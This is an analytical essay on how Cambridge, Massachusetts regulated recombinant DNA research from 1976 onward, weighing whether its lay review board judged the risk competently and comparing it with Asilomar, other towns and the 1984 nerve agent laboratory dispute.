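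The spill was almost the same failure King had described in his own laboratory in 1976. Biogen had promised to sterilise its waste, and the city had rules on training, but neither prevented one careless act. The plant still went ahead. Vellucci attended the ribbon-cutting in 1983 and joked that Biogen's treasurer was already on the way to city hall with the taxes.

By 1990, Cambridge had issued 24 permits for research and pilot facilities but had no full manufacturing plants, according to *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* (Chalfen, 1990). Chalfen, the city's former health commissioner, attributed the lack of plants to the dense population and the price of land and buildings.

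### Which conditions survived

The version of the ordinance that the City of Cambridge now publishes, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), shows which of the original rules lasted. It uses NIH's newer names for the physical containment levels, BL1 to BL4.

| Rule in 1977 | Position since 1993 |
|---|---|
| Safety manual and staff training | Kept. The manual must also cover waste disposal. |
| Community member on each institutional committee | Kept, with city approval of the member. |
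| Technician on each institutional committee | No longer in the city's rules. |
| EK2 bacteria in all P3 laboratories | Dropped. |
| Tests for strain purity and antibiotic resistance | Dropped. |
| Monitoring of workers' gut bacteria | Replaced by a medical surveillance programme that the institution designs and the city committee approves. |
| Investigation of all unusual illnesses | Replaced by a duty to report significant accidents and illnesses related to recombinant DNA within 30 days. |
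| Ban on work above P3 with EK2 | Narrowed to a ban on BL4 work. |
| City approval for each experiment that NIH moves to a lower level | Replaced by a rule that NIH amendments count as approved unless the health commissioner acts within 60 days. |
| Premises free of rodents and insects | Replaced by a duty to have an effective pest control programme. |
| Fine of $200 a day | Raised to $300 a day for each violation. |

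The conditions about people and procedures mostly lasted, but the technical ones mostly disappeared. The technical rules depended on what scientists feared in 1976. Once NIH stopped requiring specially weakened bacteria for most work, a city rule requiring them in every P3 laboratory would have been hard to defend. A manual and an independent committee member, however, are useful for almost any hazard.

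Some of the changes weakened the rules in ways that new evidence about *E. coli* does not justify. The 1993 rule on illness covers only cases "related" to recombinant DNA, so someone has to suspect the link before anyone reports it. The change in how the city handles NIH amendments is bigger. Since 1993, when the NIH relaxes a rule, the change takes effect in Cambridge unless the commissioner acts within two months. This is more practical for a small city office that cannot re-examine every federal revision, but it means that the city's rules can now loosen through inattention.

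The real value of the fine also fell, because prices more than doubled between 1977 and 1993. The city has stronger powers than the fine. It can revoke a permit after a hearing, or close a laboratory at once if a violation poses an immediate and severe threat.

### Whether regulation anchored the biotechnology industry

Cambridge is now at the centre of the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Several writers think the city's strict rules helped the cluster form, though they give different explanations of how.

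In *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage*, Lowe and Feldman (2008) compared Cambridge with Berkeley, California. They write that the two cities adopted identical biosafety ordinances, but scientists and entrepreneurs came to see the rules in opposite ways. They attribute the difference to the process, especially how far each city involved its citizens and taught them about the technology. If they are right, the review board's months of study mattered more to business than the text of the law did.

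Scheffler puts more weight on money. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses. Venture capitalists wanted to pay for scientists, not buildings, so young companies needed bank loans. Banks worried that local protests could delay construction or close a site years later. A permit under settled rules reduced that risk, and lenders and landlords began to ask the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had one.

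The experience of Repligen, a company with ties to MIT, shows how much could depend on the committee. In December 1985 Repligen told the committee that its business plan required a working laboratory by 23 January. The committee scheduled the final inspection for 21 January. Repligen's landlord was David Clem, the former councillor, who had become a property developer and mortgaged his home to help finance the building.

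Biogen's internal documents are the best evidence for Scheffler's argument, because the company had no reason to flatter the city in them. An executive explained that Cambridge was preferable because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were uncertain. Genetics Institute, which Ptashne co-founded, faced that uncertainty when it tried to open in Somerville in 1981. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and an alderman asked how they should feel about the work if it had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company gave up on the site. It then opened in Boston despite organised opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982 because it needed room to expand.

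But the same Biogen documents support a simpler explanation. The company's American advisers said that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance" and in practice required a Cambridge location. Genetics Institute wanted to be within fifteen minutes of Harvard by public transport. Scheffler (2023), in *David Clem*, adds that being near the universities gave companies access to unwritten expertise and reassured scientists that they were not leaving academic life behind. East Cambridge also had cheap industrial buildings within walking distance of MIT, and local developers like Clem were willing to convert them. After a 1980 state law limited property taxes, the city also had a strong reason to welcome new businesses.

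The comparison with California also supports more than one interpretation. Cetus, based in Berkeley, avoided possible restrictions by putting its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them. Genentech's lawyer recalled that the company chose South San Francisco partly because of protests in Berkeley. Bay Area firms could avoid the dispute and stay close to the universities, which was harder around Cambridge. This difference could explain the contrast between Cambridge and Berkeley even if public deliberation had no effect. The Bay Area became a leading centre for biotechnology anyway. *Accounting for Emergence and Novelty in Boston and Bay Area Biotechnology* (Owen-Smith and Powell, 2006) also emphasises that the two regions succeeded by very different routes, so strict local rules cannot have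 been necessary for success.

The timing is also a problem, because Biogen chose Cambridge when the ordinance was not legally in force and the committee barely existed. The company came because it expected that the city had finished arguing and would now agree to stable terms. Some of the uncertainty elsewhere came from the Cambridge controversy, which had led people in nearby towns to worry about recombinant DNA.

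The industry later behaved as if it valued such rules. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, its trade association, offered towns a model ordinance based on the NIH guidelines and in 2009 began to rate towns from bronze to platinum. In *Proposed biosafety ordinance would improve economic opportunity in Lynn* (Boncore, 2022), the council's then head promised Lynn the top rating if it passed such a law. About ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. But the council objected to rules that Boston proposed, warning that they "would severely limit, not support" the industry's growth (quoted in The Scientist, *Boston to regulate research*).

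Ninety communities share these rules, so the rules also cannot explain why companies cluster in one of them. The universities are the more likely reason the industry settled in this area. Regulation probably helped Cambridge win companies that might otherwise have gone to a neighbouring town, and made it easier for them to borrow. That is a smaller effect than the word "anchor" suggests, but it is still a good answer to the fear in 1977 that strict rules would drive research away. This effect does not show whether the rules made anyone safer.

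### The Cambridge system in 2026

The Cambridge Biohazards Committee is now the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, with much the same membership rules as in 1977. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, has chaired it since 1998. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits, more than five times the total in 1990.

Anyone who wants to use recombinant DNA in the city needs a permit and must renew it every year. Biogen had fought an annual review in 1981, fearing that the city could refuse to renew its permit. Under the 1993 ordinance, the city can refuse only after a hearing, and only if the holder has materially broken the rules. Permit holders pay for the committee's staff and consultants, so enforcement no longer depends on the general city budget.

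*Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector* (Lipson, 2023) describes the review process. Applicants tell the committee about their research, the organisms they will use, their floor plans, safety training and waste-removal contracts. Inspectors then look at how waste leaves the building, whether the airflow and safety cabinets are certified, and what the institution's own biosafety committee has recorded in its minutes. For minor changes, they may accept photographs instead of a visit.

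Most of the lay involvement now happens on those institutional committees. Lipson's list of duties for permit holders includes having two community members on each committee, one more than the ordinance requires. With 130 companies, that would mean about 260 seats, though some residents may fill more than one. The city runs training sessions, has staged a mock committee meeting and invites volunteers to send their CVs. Lipson calls the arrangement a compromise between self-governance by researchers and public accountability.

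Lipson also says that most laboratories use organisms that do not infect people, and that recent local complaints have been about noise, light, parking and housing. He contrasts this with fearful debates in towns that are new to the industry, and thinks Cambridge residents feel protected by the process. He runs that process, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but others can easily check how the complaints have changed.

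### NIH's plan to replace its guidelines

The Cambridge ordinance still depends on the NIH guidelines. NIH began reviewing its biosafety rules in September 2025 and released a draft policy on 19 August 2026, which the public could comment on until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page states that the final version will replace the guidelines.

A comparison by NIH (2026) lists the main changes:

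- The policy would cover natural disease-causing organisms and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but not modified plants.
- Institutions would give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years instead of updating their committee registration each year.
- One committee member, or a few, could approve some types of lower-risk work on behalf of the whole committee.
- Institutional committees could allow lower containment for moderately hazardous organisms without asking NIH.
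- Institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, including those too minor to send to NIH.

The policy would still apply only to institutions with NIH support, so the gap that Clem and others found in 1976 would remain. Private companies in Cambridge would still have to follow biosafety rules mainly because the city requires it.

It is unclear which rules those would be. The ordinance adopts NIH's later "amendments, revisions or substitutions", but if NIH should "discontinue or abolish its guidelines", the version in force at that time continues to apply in Cambridge. NIH's plan could fit either description. NIH's web page describes replacing the guidelines, which sounds like a substitution. But slides from NIH (2026) describe the plan as a new framework and "not a re-write of the NIH Guidelines", which a lawyer could use to argue that NIH is abolishing the old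 ones.

If the city treated the policy as a replacement, Cambridge companies would follow the new rules, including faster approval of lower-risk work. The policy's wider scope would not automatically apply to them, because the ordinance covers only the use of recombinant DNA. A company that worked with a natural disease-causing organism but did no genetic engineering would still fall outside the ordinance.

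If the city treated the policy as abolishing the current guidelines, those guidelines would continue as local law. Harvard and MIT would have to satisfy two sets of rules, one for their grants and one for the city. Parts of the current guidelines might also become unworkable. For example, they require an institutional committee to get NIH's approval before lowering containment for any project, but NIH might no longer handle such requests for less hazardous organisms. The clause would keep protection from ending immediately, but the council would probably still have to amend the ordinance.

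## Whether the board judged the risk competently

A lay panel that judges a disputed hazard needs to be competent in four ways:

1. **Understanding.** Its members know what the evidence is and how much it can show.
2. **Discrimination.** They can tell a strong expert argument from a weak one, whoever makes it.
3. **Reasonableness.** A careful person could have made the same decision on what people knew at the time.
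4. **Independence.** Nobody with an interest in the outcome controls what they conclude.

A panel can pass one of these tests and fail another; for example, its members might understand everything and still vote as their employers wished. None of the tests requires the decision to turn out well.

### Understanding the evidence

Nobody tested the members on what they had learned, so their recommendations are the main evidence of their understanding. An especially informative one called for a national registry of people who worked with recombinant DNA, which the city had no power to create. In the comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky wrote that the NIH guidelines concentrated on the short-term risk of spreading organisms, while the board also considered agents that might cause disease only after a long delay. The board therefore wanted epidemiologists to be able to follow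 these workers' health for years.

A local registry would have been too small to distinguish a real increase in illness from chance. Suppose that a certain cancer normally strikes one person in 1,000 over twenty years, and that laboratory work with recombinant DNA doubles the risk. About four of 2,000 workers would then get the cancer instead of two, and chance alone would produce four or more cases about one time in seven. Among 50,000 workers, about 100 would get it instead of 50, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The board may have borrowed the idea of a broader registry, but it was a sensible way to look for a danger that the city's own rule on unusual illnesses would probably have missed.

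However, a joint report can't show how many of its signatories understood it. Krimsky and Brusch brought professional knowledge that the others lacked. If two or three members followed the technical argument and the rest trusted them, the unanimous vote of eight reflects the judgment of two or three people.

### Telling stronger arguments from weaker ones

The opponents' arguments varied so much in quality that they are a useful test of whether the board could tell strong arguments from weak ones. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, a statement from his debate with Meselson that autumn, Wald said that a single amino acid change in a protein takes six million years on average to become the norm for a species, while the new methods could move whole genes overnight. The contrast is striking but is little evidence of danger, because a new organism can appear overnight and die out just as fast.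 Wald added that he was not predicting that a recombinant organism would become the norm.

He also argued that the hazards must be real, since molecular biologists had been discussing them for three years. Many residents apparently reasoned the same way. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people saw the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt. The original pause showed that well-informed people in 1974 thought harm was possible, but not that it was likely. Treating caution as an admission of guilt would also discourage scientists from speaking up about the next hazard.

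Wald's best evidence came from Fort Detrick, a government centre in Maryland for work on dangerous microbes. A report prepared for NIH had counted 423 infections and three deaths there in 25 years, despite very careful containment. This is good evidence that containment does not fully protect laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about K-12, because the report's conclusion concerned research on "a highly infective agent", which K-12 was not.

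Wald therefore proposed monitoring workers steadily and moving the research to one or a few national or regional laboratories away from crowded cities.

The board's conditions largely followed the better arguments. The board required that workers be monitored, and it did not base its conditions on the pace of evolution. It also resisted overstatement from the other side. According to Park and Thacher, it rejected assurances from Harvard and NIH scientists that the guidelines gave "more-than-adequate protection" against events that were barely conceivable.

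The board dealt with the laboratory's location less convincingly. The proposal for a remote site was one of the opponents' strongest points, but the board did not explain in its conditions why the benefit of having the laboratory near the universities justified exposing more people.

### What a careful person could have decided in 1976

In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, published tests in which people swallowed large doses of K-12. The bacteria survived passage through the gut but disappeared within days. This was good evidence that K-12 would not settle in a healthy person, but the tests did not show what K-12 would do if it carried a gene that nobody had identified. According to a passage in the NIH guidelines that Wald quoted, the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on" but not known without data that mostly did not exist.

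The textbook method for such a decision is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size and compare the total with the benefit. The board could not do this, because nobody could give it a credible probability, but it could still reduce the risk. Weakened bacteria lowered the chance that an escape would cause harm, and health checks raised the chance that someone would notice an escape early. The ordinance's ban on the most hazardous experiments reduced the size of the worst likely accident. These measures help whether the initial risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

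Waiting was also a reasonable choice, because a delayed experiment can be done later but an escaped organism might be impossible to recall. Research in other cities would have continued, and Cambridge could have learned from it without taking the risk. The two-year halt that Vellucci proposed in July 1976 would have been long enough to include an important meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1977. Local scientists would have lost two years of work, most of it on experiments that few people thought dangerous.

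A careful person could have chosen either conditional permission or a temporary halt. A ban lasting until someone proved that the risk was zero would have been harder to defend, because no evidence could have proved that. Accepting the NIH guidelines unchanged would also have been hard to defend, because they did not cover companies.

### Independence from both camps

The board was clearly independent of the universities, since it imposed rules that leading scientists had told its members were unnecessary.

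The board was less independent of the wider dispute. Park and Thacher considered pressure from dissenting scientists and Cambridge's radical community a major reason the board was so critical of the official assurances. Pressure from both sides can keep either from controlling a panel, but it also makes a compromise attractive whether or not the evidence supports one. The members also relied heavily on information from people who had taken a position in the dispute, even though Sullivan had allowed them to hire their own consultants.

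### The Falmouth meeting of 1977

In June 1977, less than six months after the board reported, about fifty scientists met for two days in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. Many were specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria, who had largely been left out of the debate until then. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts, told NIH they had unanimously agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics.

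They had two main reasons. Feeding tests had shown that K-12 does not establish itself in the human gut. Researchers had also used older genetic methods to give K-12 genes that help other bacteria cause disease, and had failed to produce a fully dangerous strain. The second finding was especially reassuring, because if deliberately adding known disease genes had not made K-12 fully dangerous, a random fragment of toad DNA was very unlikely to do so.

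The agreement covered epidemics caused by K-12 itself. It did not rule out harm to a single worker whose gut briefly contained bacteria that made a toxin or a hormone. It also left open whether K-12 might pass its new DNA to a hardier strain. Bruce Levin, a population biologist who attended, wrote to NIH that the participants had not agreed such transfers were unlikely. The feeding tests mostly concerned people with normal gut bacteria rather than patients taking antibiotics.

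By late 1977 more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA had produced no sign of harm, and some of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause now thought their fears had been exaggerated. But if each investigation had an independent chance *p* of causing noticeable harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be (1 − *p*)^250. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent, so the record is strong evidence only against risks larger than that. If one investigation in 1,000 were harmful, there would still have been a 78 percent chance of a clean record. A cancer that took decades to appear would not have shown up by then.

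### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the most direct test of the original fear in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick and published the results in 1979. They wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus, which was close to what Pollack had feared in 1971 from Berg's SV40 experiment.

The researchers used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in young hamsters. Infected mice make antibodies, so a blood test can reveal even an infection that causes no illness. They inserted the complete viral DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened K-12, and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. None of these mice became infected.

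They also injected the recombinant DNA without the bacteria. A plasmid with one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA free with an enzyme. DNA from a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end could infect mice, probably because a mouse cell can recombine the two copies and release one complete ring of viral DNA. But it was far less infectious than the natural virus.

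The Fort Detrick results were reassuring on the main question, because putting a tumour virus into gut bacteria made it much less dangerous, even when the bacteria were injected into mice. The Distillations episode on the controversy presents the results simply as reassuring, but the infections from the double copies showed that the form of the inserted DNA mattered. The experiments also tested only one virus, in rodents, so they could not rule out harm from toxin genes, hormone genes or unidentified fragments.

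The board could not have seen these results, because the work began more than a year after the board reported. Scientists also could not have done the work in Cambridge, where the ordinance prohibited experiments that needed P4 containment. If every city had adopted the same ban, scientists could not have run the test that gave the best reason to relax it, though a strict local rule can make sense for a crowded city.

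### Why a safe outcome proves little

Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. That record does not by itself show that the board judged the risk competently. If the danger was always tiny, any panel that approved the research would look wise today, even one that decided at random.

Suppose a careful panel allows research only when the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, while a careless one accepts a chance of one in 50. Both would avoid disaster at least 98 percent of the time, so a safe outcome is weak evidence that a panel was careful. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of panel equally likely would raise the probability that the panel was careful from 50 percent to only about 50.5 percent. A disaster would be much stronger evidence against the panel, though even a careful one is sometimes unlucky.

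Judging the board by later results can also make it look worse than it was. Later tests suggested that some of its conditions were unnecessary, but the members had to decide without those results. The safe record can't show that the conditions were foolish in January 1977, and because places with weaker rules also had no crisis, it can't show that the conditions prevented one either.

### Sound reasoning or deference

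The board's main conclusion agreed with that of most scientists who spoke on the subject. The board could have reached it by weighing the evidence or by believing the most eminent witnesses. But expert opinion was divided, so even a panel that wanted to defer had to choose whom to follow. In April 1976, the Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* described three schools of thought.

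To distinguish reasoning from deference, one needs cases in which the evidence and the eminence of the speakers point in different directions. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- private votes with written reasons, taken every few weeks, to show whether members changed their minds after new data or after a famous visitor;
- a comparison of two similar panels that hear the same arguments from speakers whose credentials have been swapped;
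- a badly designed proposal with distinguished supporters, to see whether the panel would refuse it;
- recommendations that depart from the majority view, with reasons that outsiders can check.

The Cambridge record contains only the last of these. Scientists at Harvard and NIH thought the NIH guidelines sufficient, but the board went beyond them on training, committee membership, bacteria and health checks, so it did not simply defer to those scientists.

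The board may have deferred to other experts, since it borrowed its extra conditions from other groups, including a limit on the EK2 rule that Michigan had chosen partly to save money.

Compromise is another possible explanation. The supporters got permission and the opponents got restrictions, as one would expect from a panel that wanted to end an argument. According to Distillations, one member compared reaching the decision to a trial in which jurors agree by wearing one another out. That makes the unanimous vote less impressive, because the eight members did not reach their opinions independently. But a wish to compromise would explain only why the board added some conditions, not why most of them addressed a specific weakness in the federal rules. The best explanation is that the members chose sensibly among ideas that specialists had already worked out, which takes skill, though less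 than estimating the hazard themselves.

### Scientists who thought the exercise needless

Some scientists objected to any lay involvement. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed a research institute owned by the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche and sat on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, feared "brush fires" if communities helped decide about biohazards. In remarks quoted by Park and Thacher, he said that letting non-scientists question this work would open scientists up "to all kinds of things". *Who Decides Who Decides?*, an article from the same period, linked such fears to most academics' belief that people outside a field should not arbitrarily restrict its research. A university that gave up its exclusive right to decide on recombinant DNA would probably set a precedent for other subjects.

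The precedent was real, but the argument from free inquiry does not settle the matter. Wald replied that scientists must be free to ask any question they like but "can't be free to endanger their fellow human beings". The board had to judge a method that might affect the neighbours, and did not tell anyone which questions about genes to ask.

A better objection is that the city asked the wrong people. The Falmouth specialists reached a clearer conclusion about K-12 in two days than the board did in a hundred hours. If someone had brought them together a year earlier, Cambridge might have had an authoritative answer on the risk of epidemics before the moratorium began.

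This is a strong argument for having the right specialists assess the hazard, but it also counts against the scientists who had been in charge. As Fredrickson recalled, many molecular biologists had received "only rudimentary instruction" in handling disease-causing microbes or in how microbes live outside the laboratory, even though the crucial question was about infection rather than genes. It took a public dispute to make this gap in their expertise obvious. Even the Falmouth group could not have told residents whether to accept the remaining risk to workers, or whether companies should have to obey the rules.

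### Critics who thought the question too narrow

The radical critics thought the board had answered a minor question well. Park and Thacher wanted it to ask who would gain from genetic engineering, who would bear the risks and indirect costs, and which alternatives society was neglecting. For example, supporters promised new treatments for disease, but better social conditions might prevent more of it. The geneticist Jon Beckwith, whose group had found a way to purify a bacterial gene in 1969, gave a related reason for staying out of the field. He wrote in Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA* that he did not want to contribute to a technology he expected to have "profound and harmful effects on this society", a concern that safety cabinets could not address.

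Scientists at Asilomar had limited their discussion to biohazards, and the board largely did the same. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, later called Asilomar a poor model for governing gene editing and argued for more inclusive deliberation. If experts decide in advance what counts as a risk, a lay panel may never consider the questions that matter most to the public, even if it is free to reach its own judgment.

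Wald partly agreed. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, he said that people turned to safety "with relief" because it was "a smaller and more handleable subject", and regretted it. But a manageable subject is an advantage when a panel has four months. The board also acknowledged that it was leaving out the social and ethical questions, and called in its report for "the broadest possible dialogue" on them. It said that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify imposing risks on the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The board's verdict was only a start by that standard, because eight informed residents had accepted the risks on behalf of about 100,000 others.

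Deliberate misuse fell within the board's narrow instructions, so they do not excuse its silence on the subject. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from Asilomar and could have improved the participants' understanding of that threat. He was one of the best-known participants in the Cambridge debate, yet the board overlooked the subject.

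Park and Thacher also thought that the board might have taken a stronger stand if residents' suspicions had been better organised. They write that a ban on P3 and P4 research nearly passed, but the 6–5 vote they report is impossible for a council of nine. More public pressure could properly have changed how much risk the board would accept, but not its view of how likely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

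### The claim that better-prepared advocates won

Supporters of the research had famous witnesses, months to win people over and the backing of wealthy universities. Many of their opponents were volunteers. If Waddell is right that trust and feeling influenced the decision, these advantages may have mattered more than the board's public reasons suggest.

Polish is hard to separate from substance, because people with better data usually find it easier to argue well. The critics were also better equipped than this account implies. They included a Nobel laureate, an MIT molecular biologist and technicians who knew what happened in the lab. The board adopted several measures the critics wanted, though King recalled in the Distillations interview that he and his allies were upset because the controls were "a little too lax".

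If the objection is correct, a panel that heard equally skilled advocates on both sides would have decided differently. A few of the board's choices might have changed, especially on location, where the opponents had a strong case. But the board probably still would have allowed research with K-12, because the feeding tests supported that decision regardless of who presented them.

### How much the praise from Wald and Meselson proves

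Dalton recorded praise from two men, of whom only Wald had been on the losing side. His approval is good evidence that the board treated his side fairly and that its members had learned a great deal, since he had taught biology for decades and could recognise an ignorant question.

Wald had a reason to be generous to the board. He wanted the public to have a say in such decisions, and attacking the first citizen panel would have helped those who didn't. Meselson had largely won, so it was easy for him to approve, though he still objected to the EK2 rule. Their praise supports the view that the board understood the issue and was fair, but it doesn't show that the verdict was right, because Wald still thought it was wrong.

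## Other lay bodies faced with disputed technical hazards

Comparing the Cambridge board with other lay bodies gives some idea of how much its verdict depended on the particular panel, hazard and city, though any two of the cases differ in more than one respect.

### Other towns and recombinant DNA

Soon after Cambridge passed its 1977 ordinance, Princeton, Berkeley, Emeryville and Amherst passed laws of their own, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering*. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, later counted 13 communities with such laws, ten of them in Massachusetts. Its report *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986) concluded that none of the 13 had placed an undue burden on research.

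The towns did not reach their decisions independently, so this is weaker support for the Cambridge verdict than it looks. Several modelled their citizen reviews closely on Cambridge's, and Berkeley copied parts of the ordinance word for word. Copying would have repeated any mistake Cambridge had made. The finding about burdens also concerns the burdens on scientists, so it provides little evidence of whether the towns judged the hazard well.

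Other university towns did not follow Cambridge's example. Jen (1976) reported in *New Haven Voices No Objections To Yale P3 Lab* that Yale was planning a P3 laboratory in New Haven in late 1976, and that a member of the university's safety committee expected no intervention from the city. In Ann Arbor, the mayor quietly tabled a motion that was heading for defeat (European Stars and Stripes, 1977). Lay panels mostly appeared where scientists or politicians had already started a public fight, so their members probably faced more pressure than members of a panel on a quieter subject would.

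Berger (1978), in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, describes how the New York Attorney General's office held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research in October 1976 and decided that the state needed its own rules. Berger worked on the office's report. The legislature passed a bill to license the experiments, but the governor vetoed it after scientists and universities lobbied against it. The Cambridge board also had only the power to advise, but the city council it advised could make law without anyone else's signature.

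Maryland made the NIH guidelines binding on every researcher in the state, including those at private companies, which the guidelines had not bound before. Covering private companies was probably the most valuable thing Cambridge's ordinance did, and Maryland did it without a citizen panel. A lay panel may therefore be more useful for working out extra conditions and winning public acceptance than for finding an obvious gap in the law.

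A laboratory dispute in San Francisco went to court instead of to a panel. In 1985 the University of California bought an office building in the Laurel Heights neighbourhood and told residents it was for "academic" use. They later learned that 150 pharmacy researchers would work there, and sued. Spotts, in *Science, Technology, and the Public*, recounts that an appeal court criticised the university's "cavalier" conduct. The state supreme court found the environmental study inadequate but let the work continue. A judge dismissed the residents' challenge to a second study in January 1991.

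The Laurel Heights lawsuit took years, while the Cambridge board finished its study in four months. The judges ruled mainly on whether the university had prepared its environmental study properly. Spotts thinks Cambridge went better because Harvard and MIT discussed their plans openly and worked with the city. This somewhat overstates Harvard's openness, since its first public notice did not mention recombinant DNA. But once the board existed, Cambridge residents could bring it their questions about safety, whereas Laurel Heights residents had only the lawsuit.

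### Scientists judging the same hazard at Asilomar

The 1975 Asilomar conference considered much the same hazard as the Cambridge board, but with scientists instead of residents. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, was one of four lawyers among about 140 participants. His *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) gives an eyewitness account of how the scientists reached their decision.

The participants had come to make policy, but they spent nearly all of the first three days on technical talks. When someone raised a public policy question, the chair ignored it or postponed it until Wednesday night, when three of the lawyers had 20 minutes each. The scientists reacted most strongly when Dworkin told them they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He compared their fear of liability to a layperson's fear of germs crawling out of a laboratory.

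At 8.30 on the last morning, the organisers handed out a statement of about 2,500 words. Discussion began at nine and had to end by noon. Speakers proposed amendments too fast for people to write them down, and when people asked for fuller discussion, the organisers reminded them of the time. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg complained that they were being "railroaded", but the group overwhelmingly adopted the statement. Dworkin likened this to an old New England town meeting, in which the leading men made proposals and everyone else ratified them.

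Dworkin had an interest in showing that the Asilomar conference needed more lawyers, but the timetable he describes does not depend on his opinion of it. Experts, evidently, can also be emotional and hasty. The Cambridge board's procedure was better in several ways. It had months instead of days, it could return to a disputed claim, and it heard the most determined opponents, who had stayed away from Asilomar.

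The scientists had one large advantage in that they could work out a detailed scale of precautions. The Cambridge board started from the NIH guidelines that grew out of that work. Both groups concluded that most of the research should go ahead behind barriers. This agreement is some evidence that the residents did not badly misunderstand the subject, though they could also have reached it by deferring to the scientists.

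NIH later tried putting specialists and lay people on one committee. In 1978 the federal health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged its recombinant DNA advisory committee from 16 to 25 members to include more of the public. A member of the Cambridge board joined in 1979, when about 30 percent of the seats went to people from public health and public interest work. According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg and other scientists protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the issues. Their worry was reasonable, but lay members can ask the specialists on a mixed committee to explain, and a lay minority that misunderstands an issue cannot win a vote on its own.

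### The nerve agent laboratory at Arthur D. Little

In 1984 Cambridge set up another panel, and this one opposed the work it studied. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little had spent more than $750,000 on a laboratory in North Cambridge for testing chemical weapons under contract to the US Department of Defense. These were three nerve agents, including sarin, and two blister agents, which burn the skin and lungs. The firm said its research was purely defensive and aimed at finding better ways to detect the agents, destroy them and protect people from them.

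The firm told the city manager and the police and fire chiefs about the laboratory in January 1983 and asked them to keep its location and purpose confidential, to avoid attracting vandals or terrorists. The officials agreed. The secret came out that October, after the firm briefed officials in neighbouring Arlington and the town manager there insisted on telling the elected selectmen. By then the firm had all its permits and had started testing.

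At a meeting on 24 October, residents protested and the Cambridge council voted for a scientific advisory committee. Several councillors asked the firm to stop testing in the meantime, as Harvard and MIT had done in 1976, but it refused because of its contract. The city manager took five months to appoint the committee. The health commissioner banned the five agents on 13 March 1984, 13 days before the appointments. A judge soon suspended the ban while the firm challenged it.

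The committee had 16 members, including scientists, public health specialists and residents of North Cambridge. Ten had advanced degrees in a relevant subject such as chemistry or public health, so the panel was mixed rather than lay. Its chairman, Sheldon Krimsky, had sat on the 1976 board. He also wrote the study on which the Office of Technology Assessment based its account of the case, though the office had Arthur D. Little and other participants review it.

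### How the committee reasoned about sarin

The 1976 board had listened to arguments about risk without calculating it. The new committee had instructions to assess the risk, decide whether it was acceptable and advise the council on managing it. The city also hired a consulting firm to do the calculations, which went roughly as follows:

1. Assume that a certain volume of nerve agent escapes. The scenarios used 10, 100 and 500 millilitres.
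2. Calculate how far a lethal concentration would spread.
3. Estimate how many members of the public would be within that distance.

The consultants estimated that if 100 millilitres of sarin, less than half a cup, were released suddenly as a cloud of gas, 10 to 30 people might be within lethal range. They declined to say whether this was acceptable, writing that it depended on how the risk compared with others, whether people had chosen it and what benefits came with it.

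The consultants assessed the hazard and left the committee to decide whether it was acceptable. In its report of September 1984, the committee called a release "unlikely but not impossible" and found that the benefits of the research did not justify lethal risks to the public. It judged the work, in the quantities the firm used, inappropriate for such a densely populated city. A majority considered any work with these agents in the city unacceptable. The health commissioner then made the ban permanent.

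The weak point is that the probability of a release is missing. A careful person might call both a one-in-100 and a one-in-a-million annual chance "unlikely but not impossible". If a release would kill 30 people, the expected toll is three deaths per decade at the first chance and one death in about 33,000 years at the second.

Arthur D. Little objected that the committee had never explained how the agents could get out of secure containers and past the laboratory's other barriers. It also complained that one scenario assumed more agent than the firm would ever keep on site. That complaint would not affect the smaller scenarios if they were within the firm's limit, but the firm had a good case that the city should have considered an enforceable cap on quantities. The 1976 board had chosen conditions of that general kind over a ban.

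The committee could still defend its conclusion without an exact probability. Residents near the laboratory would gain almost nothing from having the tests done there rather than on a remote military base, and a remote site would expose fewer people. If moving the work would do the public little harm, even a small risk of killing the neighbours is hard to justify. The firm bore most of the loss from moving, which it estimated at nearly a million dollars for the laboratory, in addition to the lost contracts. It had some reason to feel badly treated, since city officials had known of its plans for more than a year before the ban.

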